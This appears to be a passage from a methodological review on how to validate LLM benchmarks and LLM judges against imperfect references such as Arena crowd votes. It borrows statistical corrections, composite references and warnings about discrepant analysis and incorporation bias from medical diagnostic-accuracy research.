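Dubois and colleagues deliberately made length depend on content in AlpacaEval by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The full-length answers won and the truncated ones lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps *φ* small reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. A simpler method, which averages the win rate when the model's answer is longer with the win rate when it is shorter, was even easier to exploit, and the same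 truncation raised its score by 40.8 points.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge the problem. They call their analysis "still observational", give step-by-step reasoning as an example of a shared cause, and say they want to run randomized trials. Zilinskas and colleagues, who used the same method on the French arena, warn that a model's adjusted score "should not be read as pure skill".

Measuring quality separately helps somewhat. Fradkin and colleagues found that voters prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers, so accuracy doesn't account for the whole preference. But an accuracy score may not capture completeness, since a short answer can be accurate and still leave out three of the five drugs.

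Adjustment is safer for features that the answer's content cannot influence. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests favored the answer on the left, and favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression. If the site assigns positions at random, a better answer is no more likely to appear on the left, so the position term removes only bias. The company term may also remove a real advantage, because a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began.

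### Style that the adjustment leaves out

Style control covers only length, headers, lists and bold text, so tone, emoji and word choice still affect the adjusted scores. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, a sarcastic tone lowered a model's Arena-Hard score by 96%. Adjusting the benchmark and the crowd ranking for the same four features leaves the effect of tone in both.

In the earlier example with loadings, benchmark 1 measured quality better, but benchmark 2 matched the crowd better because style raised its scores as well as the crowd's. Now suppose that style has two unrelated parts, formatting and tone, and that formatting accounts for 64% of the variance in style for both the crowd and benchmark 2. The table shows each benchmark's correlation with the crowd after we remove either formatting alone or all style from both the benchmark's scores and the crowd's.

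| | Nothing removed | Formatting removed | All style removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Adjusting for formatting narrows the gap, but benchmark 2 still matches the crowd better even though it measures quality less well. The order reverses only after adjusting for tone as well. A partial adjustment can therefore reduce the shared bias and still lead designers to choose the wrong benchmark.

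### Does the adjustment hold up on newer models?

If style control isolated the same quality in both rankings, adjusting a benchmark for style should bring it closer to the style-controlled crowd ranking. That happened in the Arena-Hard paper, but not when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 23 newer models. In their comparison, Arena-Hard's plain scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.905 with the style-controlled crowd ranking, and its style-controlled scores had a correlation of 0.882. The plain scores also correlated better when they averaged each model's Arena-Hard rank with its IFEval rank (0.946 versus 0.936).

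These differences are small. With 23 models, moving one model six places in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.021, so a single model could account for most of the drop from 0.905 to 0.882. The result means that designers can't count on the improvement reported in 2024, but it doesn't show that adjustment makes Arena-Hard worse.

The coefficients may also change. In the RSI Arena study, Huang and colleagues estimated them separately for the voting rounds before and after the agents retrained their models. The table gives the advantage, in points on Arena's scale, of one standard deviation more of each feature, with 95% intervals in brackets.

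| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) | 43 |
| List items | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) | 5 |
| Headers | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) | 4 |
| Bold text | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) | 3 |

The advantage of length more than doubled as its coefficient rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while the advantage of bold text disappeared. The increase in the length coefficient is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The two coefficients are also on slightly different scales, because the researchers standardized the features separately in each round.

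The four advantages add up to nearly the same total in both rounds, 118 and 126 points. The total correction was therefore fairly stable for a model whose answers are high on all four features, but it would have more than doubled between rounds for a model that writes long answers in plain paragraphs. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so it is hard to separate the effects of length and formatting in a regression with about a thousand votes.

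A correction of this size can determine which model ranks first. In a special round of 65 contests, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra won 18. Counting the other eight as half a win for each model gives NVIDIA Instruct a lead of about 116 rating points. Yet the two models' style-controlled ratings are almost equal, at 1,061 and 1,054. The Astra-trained model wrote the shortest answers in that stage, so the adjustment treats most of its deficit as a penalty for brevity. But voters may have marked it down because its shorter answers left out something they wanted.

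### Rewriting the answers

A more direct way to test whether style causes a preference is to change an answer's style, keep its content the same and see whether the verdict changes. Because the researcher decides which answers get the new style, better content cannot explain a changed verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early general framework for such tests, which automatically makes controlled changes to the judge's input and covers 12 biases in LLM judges.

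Rewriting answers can also separate length from completeness. Soumik padded some answers and cut others short, leaving them incomplete. The judges disagreed about the padding, but all five preferred the complete answer to the cut one in 88% to 100% of cases. Style control would give the same kind of coefficient for length to a judge that rewards padding and one that rewards completeness.

Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University used rewriting on a larger scale in *Auditing the Judge* (November 2026). Earlier studies mostly started from a list of known biases, but these researchers looked for biases in cases where people and an LLM judge had chosen different answers. They then took cases where the judge and people agreed, rewrote the answers to change one feature, and recorded how often the judge's choice changed. They used the measured effects in a regression to correct the judge's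 verdicts.

The study used 1,830 cases of disagreement from five public datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed after each kind of rewrite.

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
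| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

Professional tone, which style control doesn't measure, changed about one verdict in seven. The lowest rates of change are harder to interpret, because judges change some verdicts after any rewording. Focusing on implementation and making a list comprehensive are arguably changes to content rather than style.

GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of the list rewrites and in 36.6% of separate tests that altered an answer's length. Soumik had found the same model nearly neutral about both formatting and padding. Both results can be right, because a judge with no average preference for length may still change many individual verdicts, some in favor of the longer answer and some against it. Rewrites that shorten an answer may also remove content that the judge was right to reward.

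The regression corrected only about 31.8% of the verdicts that the rewrites had shifted, even though the researchers knew which feature they had changed and had measured its effect by experiment. Style control gets much poorer information from ordinary votes. However, this result concerns single verdicts, and some of the remaining errors might cancel out in a ranking.

All of these experiments tested LLM judges. Similar tests on the crowd would need new votes, but a feasible number. If bold text wins 52.6% of votes, as the French data suggest, showing people the same answer with and without bold text would take about 2,900 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. People who see two copies of the same text may pay unusual attention to the formatting, so it would be more realistic to show answers from two different models and add bold text to one at random. That would take about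 the same number of votes if the two models are fairly evenly matched. Researchers would also have to check that the rewriting had not added or removed any claims, which matters more when testing length than when testing bold text.

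## Can a benchmark's score be corrected when the reference's error rates are known?

Style control is an attempt to explain why people voted as they did. Medical researchers often instead accept that the reference is sometimes wrong, measure how often, and use those error rates to calculate how the new test would have compared with the truth. The calculation needs yes-or-no labels on individual cases, so it suits a judge that flags dishonest answers better than it suits a ranking of models.

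### A correction for independent errors

Suppose an LLM judge and a crowd each label the same 1,000 answers as honest or dishonest. The crowd correctly labels 80% of the dishonest answers (a sensitivity of 0.8) and 90% of the honest ones (a specificity of 0.9).

| | Crowd flags | Crowd clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 223 | 117 | 340 |
| Judge clears | 87 | 573 | 660 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

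If we treat the crowd as a gold standard, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 223/310, or 72%, and its specificity 573/690, or 83%, when both are actually 90%. The crowd's error rates are enough to recover the true values, as long as the judge's and the crowd's errors are conditionally independent.

We first find the number of dishonest answers, *D*. The crowd flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest, so

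0.8*D* + 0.1(1,000 − *D*) = 310,

which gives *D* = 300. Now let *X* be the number of dishonest answers that the judge flags and *Y* the number of honest ones. Because the errors are independent, the crowd clears 20% of the *X* and 90% of the *Y*, just as it does with any other answers:

*X* + *Y* = 340

0.2*X* + 0.9*Y* = 117.

The solution is *X* = 270 and *Y* = 70. The judge therefore flags 270 of the 300 dishonest answers and clears 630 of the 700 honest ones, which is 90% in both cases. In general,

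corrected sensitivity = (*Sp* × *J* − *B*) / (*C* − *N*(1 − *Sp*)),

where *Sp* is the crowd's specificity, *J* and *C* are the numbers of answers that the judge and the crowd flag, *B* is the number that only the judge flags, and *N* is the total. Here that is (306 − 117)/(310 − 100) = 189/210 = 0.9. The crowd's sensitivity drops out of the formula. The corrected specificity, in turn, depends on the crowd's sensitivity but not on its specificity.

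Staquet and colleagues published this correction in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) showed that it is equivalent to an older one by Gart and Buck (1966), and compared it with a different formula by Brenner (1996). In our example, Brenner's formula gives a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 78%, which is worse than no correction. It adds the crowd's errors a second time instead of removing them, as if we had kept a random 80% of the crowd's flags, flagged a random 10% of the answers the crowd cleared, and compared the judge with the result.

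### How shared errors defeat the correction

The second equation assumes that the crowd is equally likely to miss a dishonest answer whether or not the judge flagged it. That is doubtful if, for example, a confident tone and invented references fool both the judge and the crowd. The judge then mostly catches the obvious cases, which the crowd catches too.

A worse judge could have produced the same four counts. Suppose it flags 213 of the 240 dishonest answers that the crowd flagged, but only 27 of the 60 that the crowd missed. It also flags 100 of the 700 honest answers, regardless of whether the crowd flagged them. Its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 86%. The formula still gives 90% for both, because it uses only the counts. In this case the uncorrected figures of 72% and 83% are closer to the true values.

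If we know the crowd's error rates but assume nothing about how its errors relate to the judge's, these counts are compatible with any judge sensitivity from 51% to 94%. The earlier bounds for pairs of models reflect the same kind of uncertainty.

The correction can also leave the score unchanged. In the example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference had a specificity of 1, so the formula returns the apparent sensitivity of 96%, which shared errors had raised from 80%.

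Collecting more judgments doesn't help if they share the same bias. Suppose a single judgment makes a label nine times as likely to be right as wrong. Three independent judgments that agree would raise the odds to 729 to 1, but if all three depend only on the answer's length, the odds remain 9 to 1. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) proved in *JABER* that methods that assume independence can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label when judgments share a persistent bias. Their method tracks two explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and can switch to a different kind of check, such as obtaining a new label or sending the case to an arbitrator.

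### How the formulas performed in tests

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated studies of 50 to 1,000 people, with the reference sometimes better and sometimes worse than the new test. When the errors were independent, Staquet's formula recovered the true values in every scenario, although they recommend more than 200 people if the new test is better than the reference. Brenner's formula did worse than no correction. When the errors were correlated, both formulas performed poorly. The comparison did not include a second version that Brenner proposed for positively correlated errors.

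They then applied the formulas to published data on a cell test for precancerous changes in the anus. The reference was a biopsy, with an assumed sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91%. Staquet's correction raised the test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%, while Brenner's lowered it to 50%. The choice of formula could therefore decide whether doctors use the test. But the biopsy's error rates came from a study of colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, and may not hold for the anus.

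Borrowed error rates that don't fit the data can produce impossible estimates, as happened in a study of tooth decay. Dentists had found early decay in 92% of the teeth by eye, and the researchers assumed that such inspections have a sensitivity and specificity of about 80%. With those rates, inspection would flag only about 80% of teeth even if every tooth were decayed. Staquet's method therefore estimated that 120% of the teeth had decay, and it lowered the estimated specificity of a laser device from 81% to 4%. An impossible result like this is a sign that the assumed rates are wrong, but rates can also be wrong without producing one, as the example of the worse judge shows.

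Impossible values are most likely when the condition affects fewer than 10% or more than 90% of cases. This matters for benchmarks because most answers from a good model are honest and harmless. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a flawless diagnostic model on data where 10% of patients were ill. The reference labels caught every ill patient but had a specificity of 90%, so the model's sensitivity appeared to be 53%. Per 1,000 patients, the labels flagged 100 who were ill and 90 who were healthy, while the model flagged only the 100 who were ill. Staquet's formula would correct the sensitivity to 100%, but it would give 126% if we wrongly put the labels' specificity at 88%.

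The correction also makes estimates less precise. In the 1,000-answer example, the 95% interval for the corrected sensitivity is about ±7 points, even if we know the crowd's error rates exactly. With true labels for the 300 dishonest answers, it would be about ±3 points. In *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test*, Habibzadeh (2022) worked through a case in which the reference's error rates were themselves estimated from a sample. The corrected sensitivity was 95%, with an interval from 77% to 100%. A smaller study against a gold standard would have narrowed the interval to between 90% and 100%.

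### Correcting a model's score for the judge's errors

Recent work on language models uses a related correction for a different purpose. The medical formulas estimate how good the judge is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take the judge's sensitivity and specificity as measured against human labels, and use them to correct a model's score. If the judge gives a positive verdict on a share *p* of the answers, then

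corrected share = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on disease screening. Our judge flagged 34% of the answers, and its true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, so the corrected share of dishonest answers is 0.24/0.8 = 30%. For a win rate, a positive verdict means the judge preferred the model's answer, and sensitivity is the share of the model's wins with human voters that the judge also counts as wins.

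Researchers usually estimate the judge's rates on a small calibration set that people have labeled. The interval for the corrected score *θ* must allow for errors in those estimates as well as in *p*:

variance ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Here *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases in the calibration set. Increasing *n* shrinks only the first term of the variance.

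Lee and colleagues tested the method on Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the calibration set. The correction reduced the error in the average win rate for all six. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

"True" here means the win rate among Arena's voters. If a benchmark is meant to measure something other than voter preference, the method corrects the judge's disagreements with the voters but not the voters' own errors.

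Those errors can also make the correction fail on a new model. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased even when the calibration answers are better or worse than the answers under test, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. They contrast this with prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative that adds the average gap between human and judge scores in the calibration set to the judge's average score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats both as ways of handling measurement error, one mostly used in medicine and the other in machine learning. But error rates measured against a flawed crowd don't stay the same. When dishonest answers are rarer, a larger share of the crowd's flags are false alarms, so the judge appears to miss more dishonest answers.

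Suppose we calibrate our judge on the 1,000 answers, treating the crowd as the truth, and get a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 83%. We then test a second model, which is dishonest in 10% of its answers. The judge flags 18% of the model's answers, and the formula corrects this to 1.9%, which matches neither the true 10% nor the 17% that the crowd would have flagged.

### Does a judge save human labels?

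Even with perfect human labels, using them to calibrate a judge can give a less accurate win rate than averaging the same number of labels directly. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and a model's true win rate is 50%. With 200 human labels for calibration, half for wins and half for losses, and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected win rate is accurate to within about 9 percentage points. Ignoring the judge and averaging 200 human labels gives a win rate accurate to within about 7 points.

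Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that recognizes wins and losses equally well must be right at least 85% of the time to save any labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena comparisons met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. The 85% threshold is demanding for preference votes, since Arena's own voters agreed with Chiang and colleagues' graduate students less often than that. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition.

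*The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, reached a similar conclusion. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, correctly accepted most successes but also accepted many failures, and even a large number of its labels could not replace a modest number of human labels.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models mark each other's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. In just 6 of the 56 pairings, calibrating the judge would have required fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly. On a test that also included images, calibration would not have saved labels in any pairing. Calibrating a judge could take more labels than direct checking even when the judge was accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 marked GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the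 questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. Calibrating Claude would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking.

### Adding the human labels' own errors

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues extend the correction to human labels that contain errors, treating them as a second imperfect test with its own sensitivity and false-positive rate. Correcting the judge's rates then uses the same two equations as the 1,000-answer example, so the extended method amounts to Staquet's correction followed by Rogan and Gladen's. For the second model above, we would first use the crowd's rates to find the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, which are both 90%. The judge's 18% then becomes (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 10%, which is correct.

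The correction requires known human error rates, and the judge's and the humans' errors must be independent given the correct label. Style bias is a reason to doubt that independence. Choi and colleagues also point out that estimating the human error rates requires a separate calibration set with more reliable labels, and that adding ordinary human labels cannot reduce the uncertainty in those estimates. If the humans' reliability is unknown, one human label per answer is not enough to determine a model's accuracy without further assumptions.

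The paper's experiments did not test this extension. They took the human labels from the answer keys of multiple-choice tests, so the labels had no errors and there was no open-ended writing to judge.

### When only a range is known

Researchers may not know a judge's exact error rates, but they may still be able to say that it wrongly flags between 5% and 15% of acceptable answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that best explain the labels while keeping the error rates within such a range. An earlier version of the method, in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, relied on known bounds, while the November 2026 version calculates them from a small set of human labels. Both versions need human labels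 as well as bounds, and both treat those labels as reliable.

On a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, the method had a modest benefit, reducing the mean squared error by around 9% compared with the strongest existing methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% when there were few human labels.

Wrong assumptions can do more damage than this. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values biases the result, and that collecting more data does not remove the bias. When failures are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. If 5% of answers are failures, an error in the assumed false-positive rate biases the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

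We can apply the same idea to the crowd by trying a range of rates in Staquet's formula. If the crowd's specificity in the 1,000-answer example is between 0.88 and 0.92, the judge's corrected sensitivity is between 96% and 85%. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting 90%, but the calculation still assumes independent errors.

### Where could a crowd's error rates come from?

In medicine, the reference's error rates usually come from earlier studies that compared it with a better reference. For a crowd, the closest equivalent would be mixing answers with known faults into those visitors see. About 860 answers known to be honest would be enough to measure a specificity near 0.9 to within 2 percentage points. But visitors would have to label answers as honest or dishonest, and on Arena they choose the better of two answers.

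Another option is to have experts recheck a sample of the crowd's labels. Experts also make mistakes, and *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreements between them of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in interpreting satellite images. Experts who discuss their disagreements and look up the facts should do better, but they may still share the crowd's preference for well-presented answers. Error rates can also be estimated without a trusted reference, from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests, but this requires assumptions about how the tests' errors are related.

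Error rates measured on questions with known answers may not apply to open-ended ones. They vary even among questions that can be checked. For example, Remeli and Hardt's small LLM judge ranked models much less accurately on SimpleQA than on MMLU-Pro. A crowd's error rates are also likely to vary between subjects such as school mathematics and tax law.

Open-ended answers also leave more room for style to affect the verdict. A reader can compare two solutions to an equation by their final numbers but can't compare two pieces of career advice that way, so layout and tone may count for more with the advice. Error rates measured on equations would then be too low for advice. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that judges' error rates may likewise change with an answer's length, its style or the type of prompt. Some open-ended requests may not even have an error rate to measure, because people disagree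 about what makes an answer good.

An average error rate can also hide a correlation between the crowd's errors and the judge's. Suppose half of the dishonest answers are polished and half are plain. The crowd catches 65% of the polished ones and 95% of the plain ones, while the judge catches 82% and 98%. Within each group, their errors are independent. Overall, the crowd catches 80% and the judge 90%, so if their errors were independent across all dishonest answers, 2% of those answers would be missed by both. The actual share is 3.2%, because both miss polished answers more often than plain ones.

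Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the score within each group and then combining the results. Doing the same for the crowd's errors would remove the correlation in this example. On real data, this would work only if the groups captured everything that misleads both the judge and the crowd. It would also require separate crowd error rates for polished and plain open-ended answers.

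## Does combining several imperfect references help?

When medical researchers can't measure a reference's error rates, they often add more tests, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. A composite reference combines several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) sets out the method and requires that the composite exclude the new test. Whether the composite improves on a single reference depends on the rule and on whether the tests make different mistakes.

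### Three rules for yes-or-no tests

Suppose three tests label the 1,000 answers from the earlier example, of which 300 are dishonest. Each test is as accurate as the crowd was, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the tests' errors are independent. An "any positive" rule flags an answer if at least one test flags it, so it misses a dishonest answer only when all three tests miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But it clears an honest answer only when all three tests clear it, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³). An "all positive" rule flags an answer only if all three tests flag it, and a majority rule requires at least two.

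The last two columns of the table show how well an LLM judge would appear to perform if we treated each reference as a gold standard. The judge's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers mislabeled | Judge's apparent sensitivity | Judge's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 90% | 130 | 72% | 83% |
| Any positive | 99% | 73% | 192 | 59% | 90% |
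| All positive | 51% | 99.9% | 147 | 90% | 76% |
| Majority | 90% | 97% | 51 | 85% | 86% |

The majority rule works best here, though it still makes the judge look worse than it is. The "any positive" rule mislabels more answers than a single test does, because a false alarm from any of the three tests produces a wrong label. That rule suits tests that almost never give false alarms, such as culture for chlamydia, which misses some infections but rarely detects one that isn't there.

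Adding tests can therefore make a composite worse. Under the "any positive" rule, one test mislabels 130 answers, two mislabel 145 and three mislabel 192. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) derived the general result in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, concluding that the rule is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only if no component gives false alarms and the composite's errors are independent of the new test's.

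Dendukuri and colleagues (2018) showed in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* that estimates also depend on how common the condition is. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were dishonest, the judge's apparent sensitivity under "any positive" would fall from 59% to 33%, even though neither the judge nor the tests had changed.

### When do errors cancel out?

Majority voting is the natural way to combine rankings, because neither order of two models counts as the "positive" result. Suppose three references each order 80% of model pairs correctly, with independent errors. All three are right on 51.2% of pairs and exactly two on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. But if two of the references share every error, their shared answer is always the majority, which is then right on 80% of pairs, the same as a single reference.

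With other patterns of error, the majority's accuracy can range from 70% to 100%. It is lowest when every error is shared by exactly two references, and reaches 100% when no two references err on the same pair.

A larger panel helps only with errors that its members don't share. With five independent references of the same accuracy, a majority vote would be right on 94% of pairs. If style misleads every reference on the same 10% of pairs, the majority can't exceed 90% however many references we add.

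Adding weak references to a good one can also reduce accuracy. If one reference is right on 90% of pairs and two others on 70% each, their majority vote is right on only 87%, even if their errors are independent. Giving the best reference more weight would help, but researchers would first have to know which one is best.

Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, recommend combining tests that examine different biological aspects of a disease, so that one test can correct another's errors. The usual composite for one kind of pneumonia does not do this, because it combines cultures of blood, sputum and other airway samples. A patient who has already taken antibiotics may test negative on all of them. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, describe a review of 27 studies suggesting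 that a urine test detects more cases than this composite.

Adding votes from the French arena Compar:IA to Arena's would be a similar mistake. It would reduce random error and bring in different users, but voters on both sites favor long answers with bold text.

Researchers could instead keep only the pairs on which all references agree. With three independent references that are each right on 80% of pairs, this would leave 52% of the pairs, and the agreed order would be right for 98% of those. However, these would mostly be the easy pairs. The FDA, the US medical regulator, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use. References that share a bias can also agree on the wrong order.

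### Expert panels

A fixed rule uses only each test's result, whereas a panel of experts can consider the reasons behind it. In medicine, panel members review a patient's symptoms, test results and sometimes later progress before agreeing on a diagnosis. Suppose four pharmacists compare two answers about a drug. Three prefer the neater one, but the fourth notices that it gives a dangerous dose. The dangerous answer would win a vote, but the pharmacists would probably reject it if they discussed it first.

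Discussion can also spread errors, because a confident panel member can persuade the others of something false. Recording each expert's verdict before the discussion would show how often this might have happened. A panel's decisions are also harder to reproduce than those of a fixed rule.

Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, stress that panel members must not know the new test's result, since they may rely on it and make the test look more accurate. For a benchmark, this means hiding the LLM judge's verdict and explanation from the panel, since the explanation may be persuasive even when it is wrong.

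Panels take a lot of expert time. The graduate students who rechecked Arena votes spent about four minutes on each comparison. At that pace, three experts would need a combined 200 hours to judge 1,000 comparisons, not counting discussion.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements flatters a benchmark

Researchers might save money by asking experts to review only the cases where the benchmark and the crowd disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference, use another test to settle the disagreements, and correct the reference where that test contradicts it. They don't recheck the agreements because they assume that matching results are right.

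Alonzo and Pepe illustrated the problem with data on 324 people tested for chlamydia. The new test was an antigen test, the reference was culture, and a DNA test (PCR) was the tiebreaker when their results differed.

| Reference | People counted as infected | Infections found by the new test | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 20 | 87.0% | 97.7% |
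| Discrepant analysis | 26 | 24 | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Composite (culture or PCR positive) | 29 | 24 | 82.8% | 99.0% |

Discrepant analysis retested only ten people. Seven of them had a positive result on the new antigen test and a negative culture. PCR found infection in four of the seven, and all four counted in the antigen test's favor. The composite reference also required PCR for the 294 people who were negative on both tests. PCR found two more infections among them, which counted against the antigen test. If it had found nine instead of two, the antigen test's estimated sensitivity would have dropped to 66.7%. Because the two tests agreed on so many people, even a few errors among those agreements can change the estimate a great deal.

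An example from the FDA shows that the problem remains even if the retest is perfect. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. The retest matches the new test in eight of the nine disagreements, so correcting the older test's results raises agreement to 99.5%. The new test's sensitivity then appears to be 98% but is really 86%, because both tests missed the same six people.

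This procedure cannot lower agreement, since it changes only the cases where the tests disagree. Settling the nine disagreements by tossing a coin would raise agreement to about 98% on average.

Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, objected to the method on principle as well, because the new test's result helps decide who is retested and so helps determine the reference the test is judged against. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect references, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report that experts generally advise against discrepant analysis.

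Some studies still report results in this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results rose to 95.3% after further tests on 62 discrepancies. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes an investigation of the discrepancies but leaves the original performance figures unchanged.

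A better method is to recheck a random sample of the agreements too. Suppose a benchmark and a crowd agree on 800 of 1,000 comparisons. Reliable experts review all 200 disagreements and side with the benchmark in 110. They also review 100 of the agreements and find that 12 are wrong, which suggests about 96 errors among all 800. The benchmark is therefore right on about 704 + 110 = 814 comparisons, or 81%. Discrepant analysis would have given 91%. Because the experts reviewed only 100 of the agreements, the 81% estimate could be off by about 5 points either way.

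Rechecking the disagreements is enough to find out whether the benchmark or the crowd is right more often. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. In this example, the benchmark is right in 110 disagreements and the crowd in 90, so the benchmark is 2 percentage points more accurate.

*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* uses this to compare two versions of a diagnostic model. Reviewers had to settle only 307 of 4,302 cases, and the new version's estimated specificity was 87.5%, close to the 88.9% found in a separate check. But the method relied on estimates for the unreviewed cases, so it would be less reliable where nobody knows how often the two versions make the same error.

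### When a benchmark is part of its own reference

Including the new test in the composite causes incorporation bias. Suppose a benchmark is right on 80% of model pairs and its reference is the majority of its own verdict and those of two other measures. Each of the others is also right on 80%, and all errors are independent. The benchmark disagrees with the majority only when both other measures oppose it:

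0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

It therefore agrees with the majority on 84% of pairs. If the majority came from three other measures of the same accuracy, agreement would be 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or about 74%. The table shows the same calculation for a better benchmark and for a coin toss.

| Benchmark's true accuracy | Agreement with a majority that includes it | Agreement with a majority of three others |
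|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 84% | 74% |
| 50% | 66% | 50% |

Incorporation helps the worst benchmark most. The coin toss gains 16 points while the best benchmark gains only 8, so the two become harder to tell apart.

*Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis* studied three tests for a parasitic infection. Its composite reference counted patients as infected if microscopy found the parasite or if at least two of the three tests were positive. When microscopy found nothing, a test's positive result could therefore count as one of the two needed to confirm it.

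The bias can also come from established diagnostic criteria. In *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*, Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016) examined a protein test that was already part of the standard criteria for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. Reassessing the test against those criteria means comparing it partly with itself. An autopsy would avoid this, but few patients have one.

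The closest counterpart in model evaluation would be using a composite reference that includes GPT-4o's verdicts to validate a benchmark that GPT-4o judges. Using another model from the same company might cause a weaker version of the problem, because the two models could share many preferences.

When a benchmark's judge is trained on crowd votes, the reference has helped to build the benchmark. If designers validate the judge on the same votes, some of the agreement may come from memorization. Using new votes would prevent this, but the judge's scores would still reflect the voters' taste for style.

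Taking prompts from the crowd's platform, as Arena-Hard does, is less serious because neither the benchmark nor the reference uses the other's verdicts. If the target is how well models answer the questions Arena's visitors ask, using those questions is a strength. But if the target is broader, the shared prompts can inflate agreement. For example, if the benchmark and the reference both include many programming questions, a model that is unusually good at programming would do well in both rankings, even if it gives poor medical advice.

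### Combining votes, experts and answer keys

A plausible composite reference for alignment benchmarks would combine crowd votes, expert comparisons and tests with checkable answers. Averaging AlignEval with IFEval is different because it combined two benchmarks but kept Arena as the only reference.

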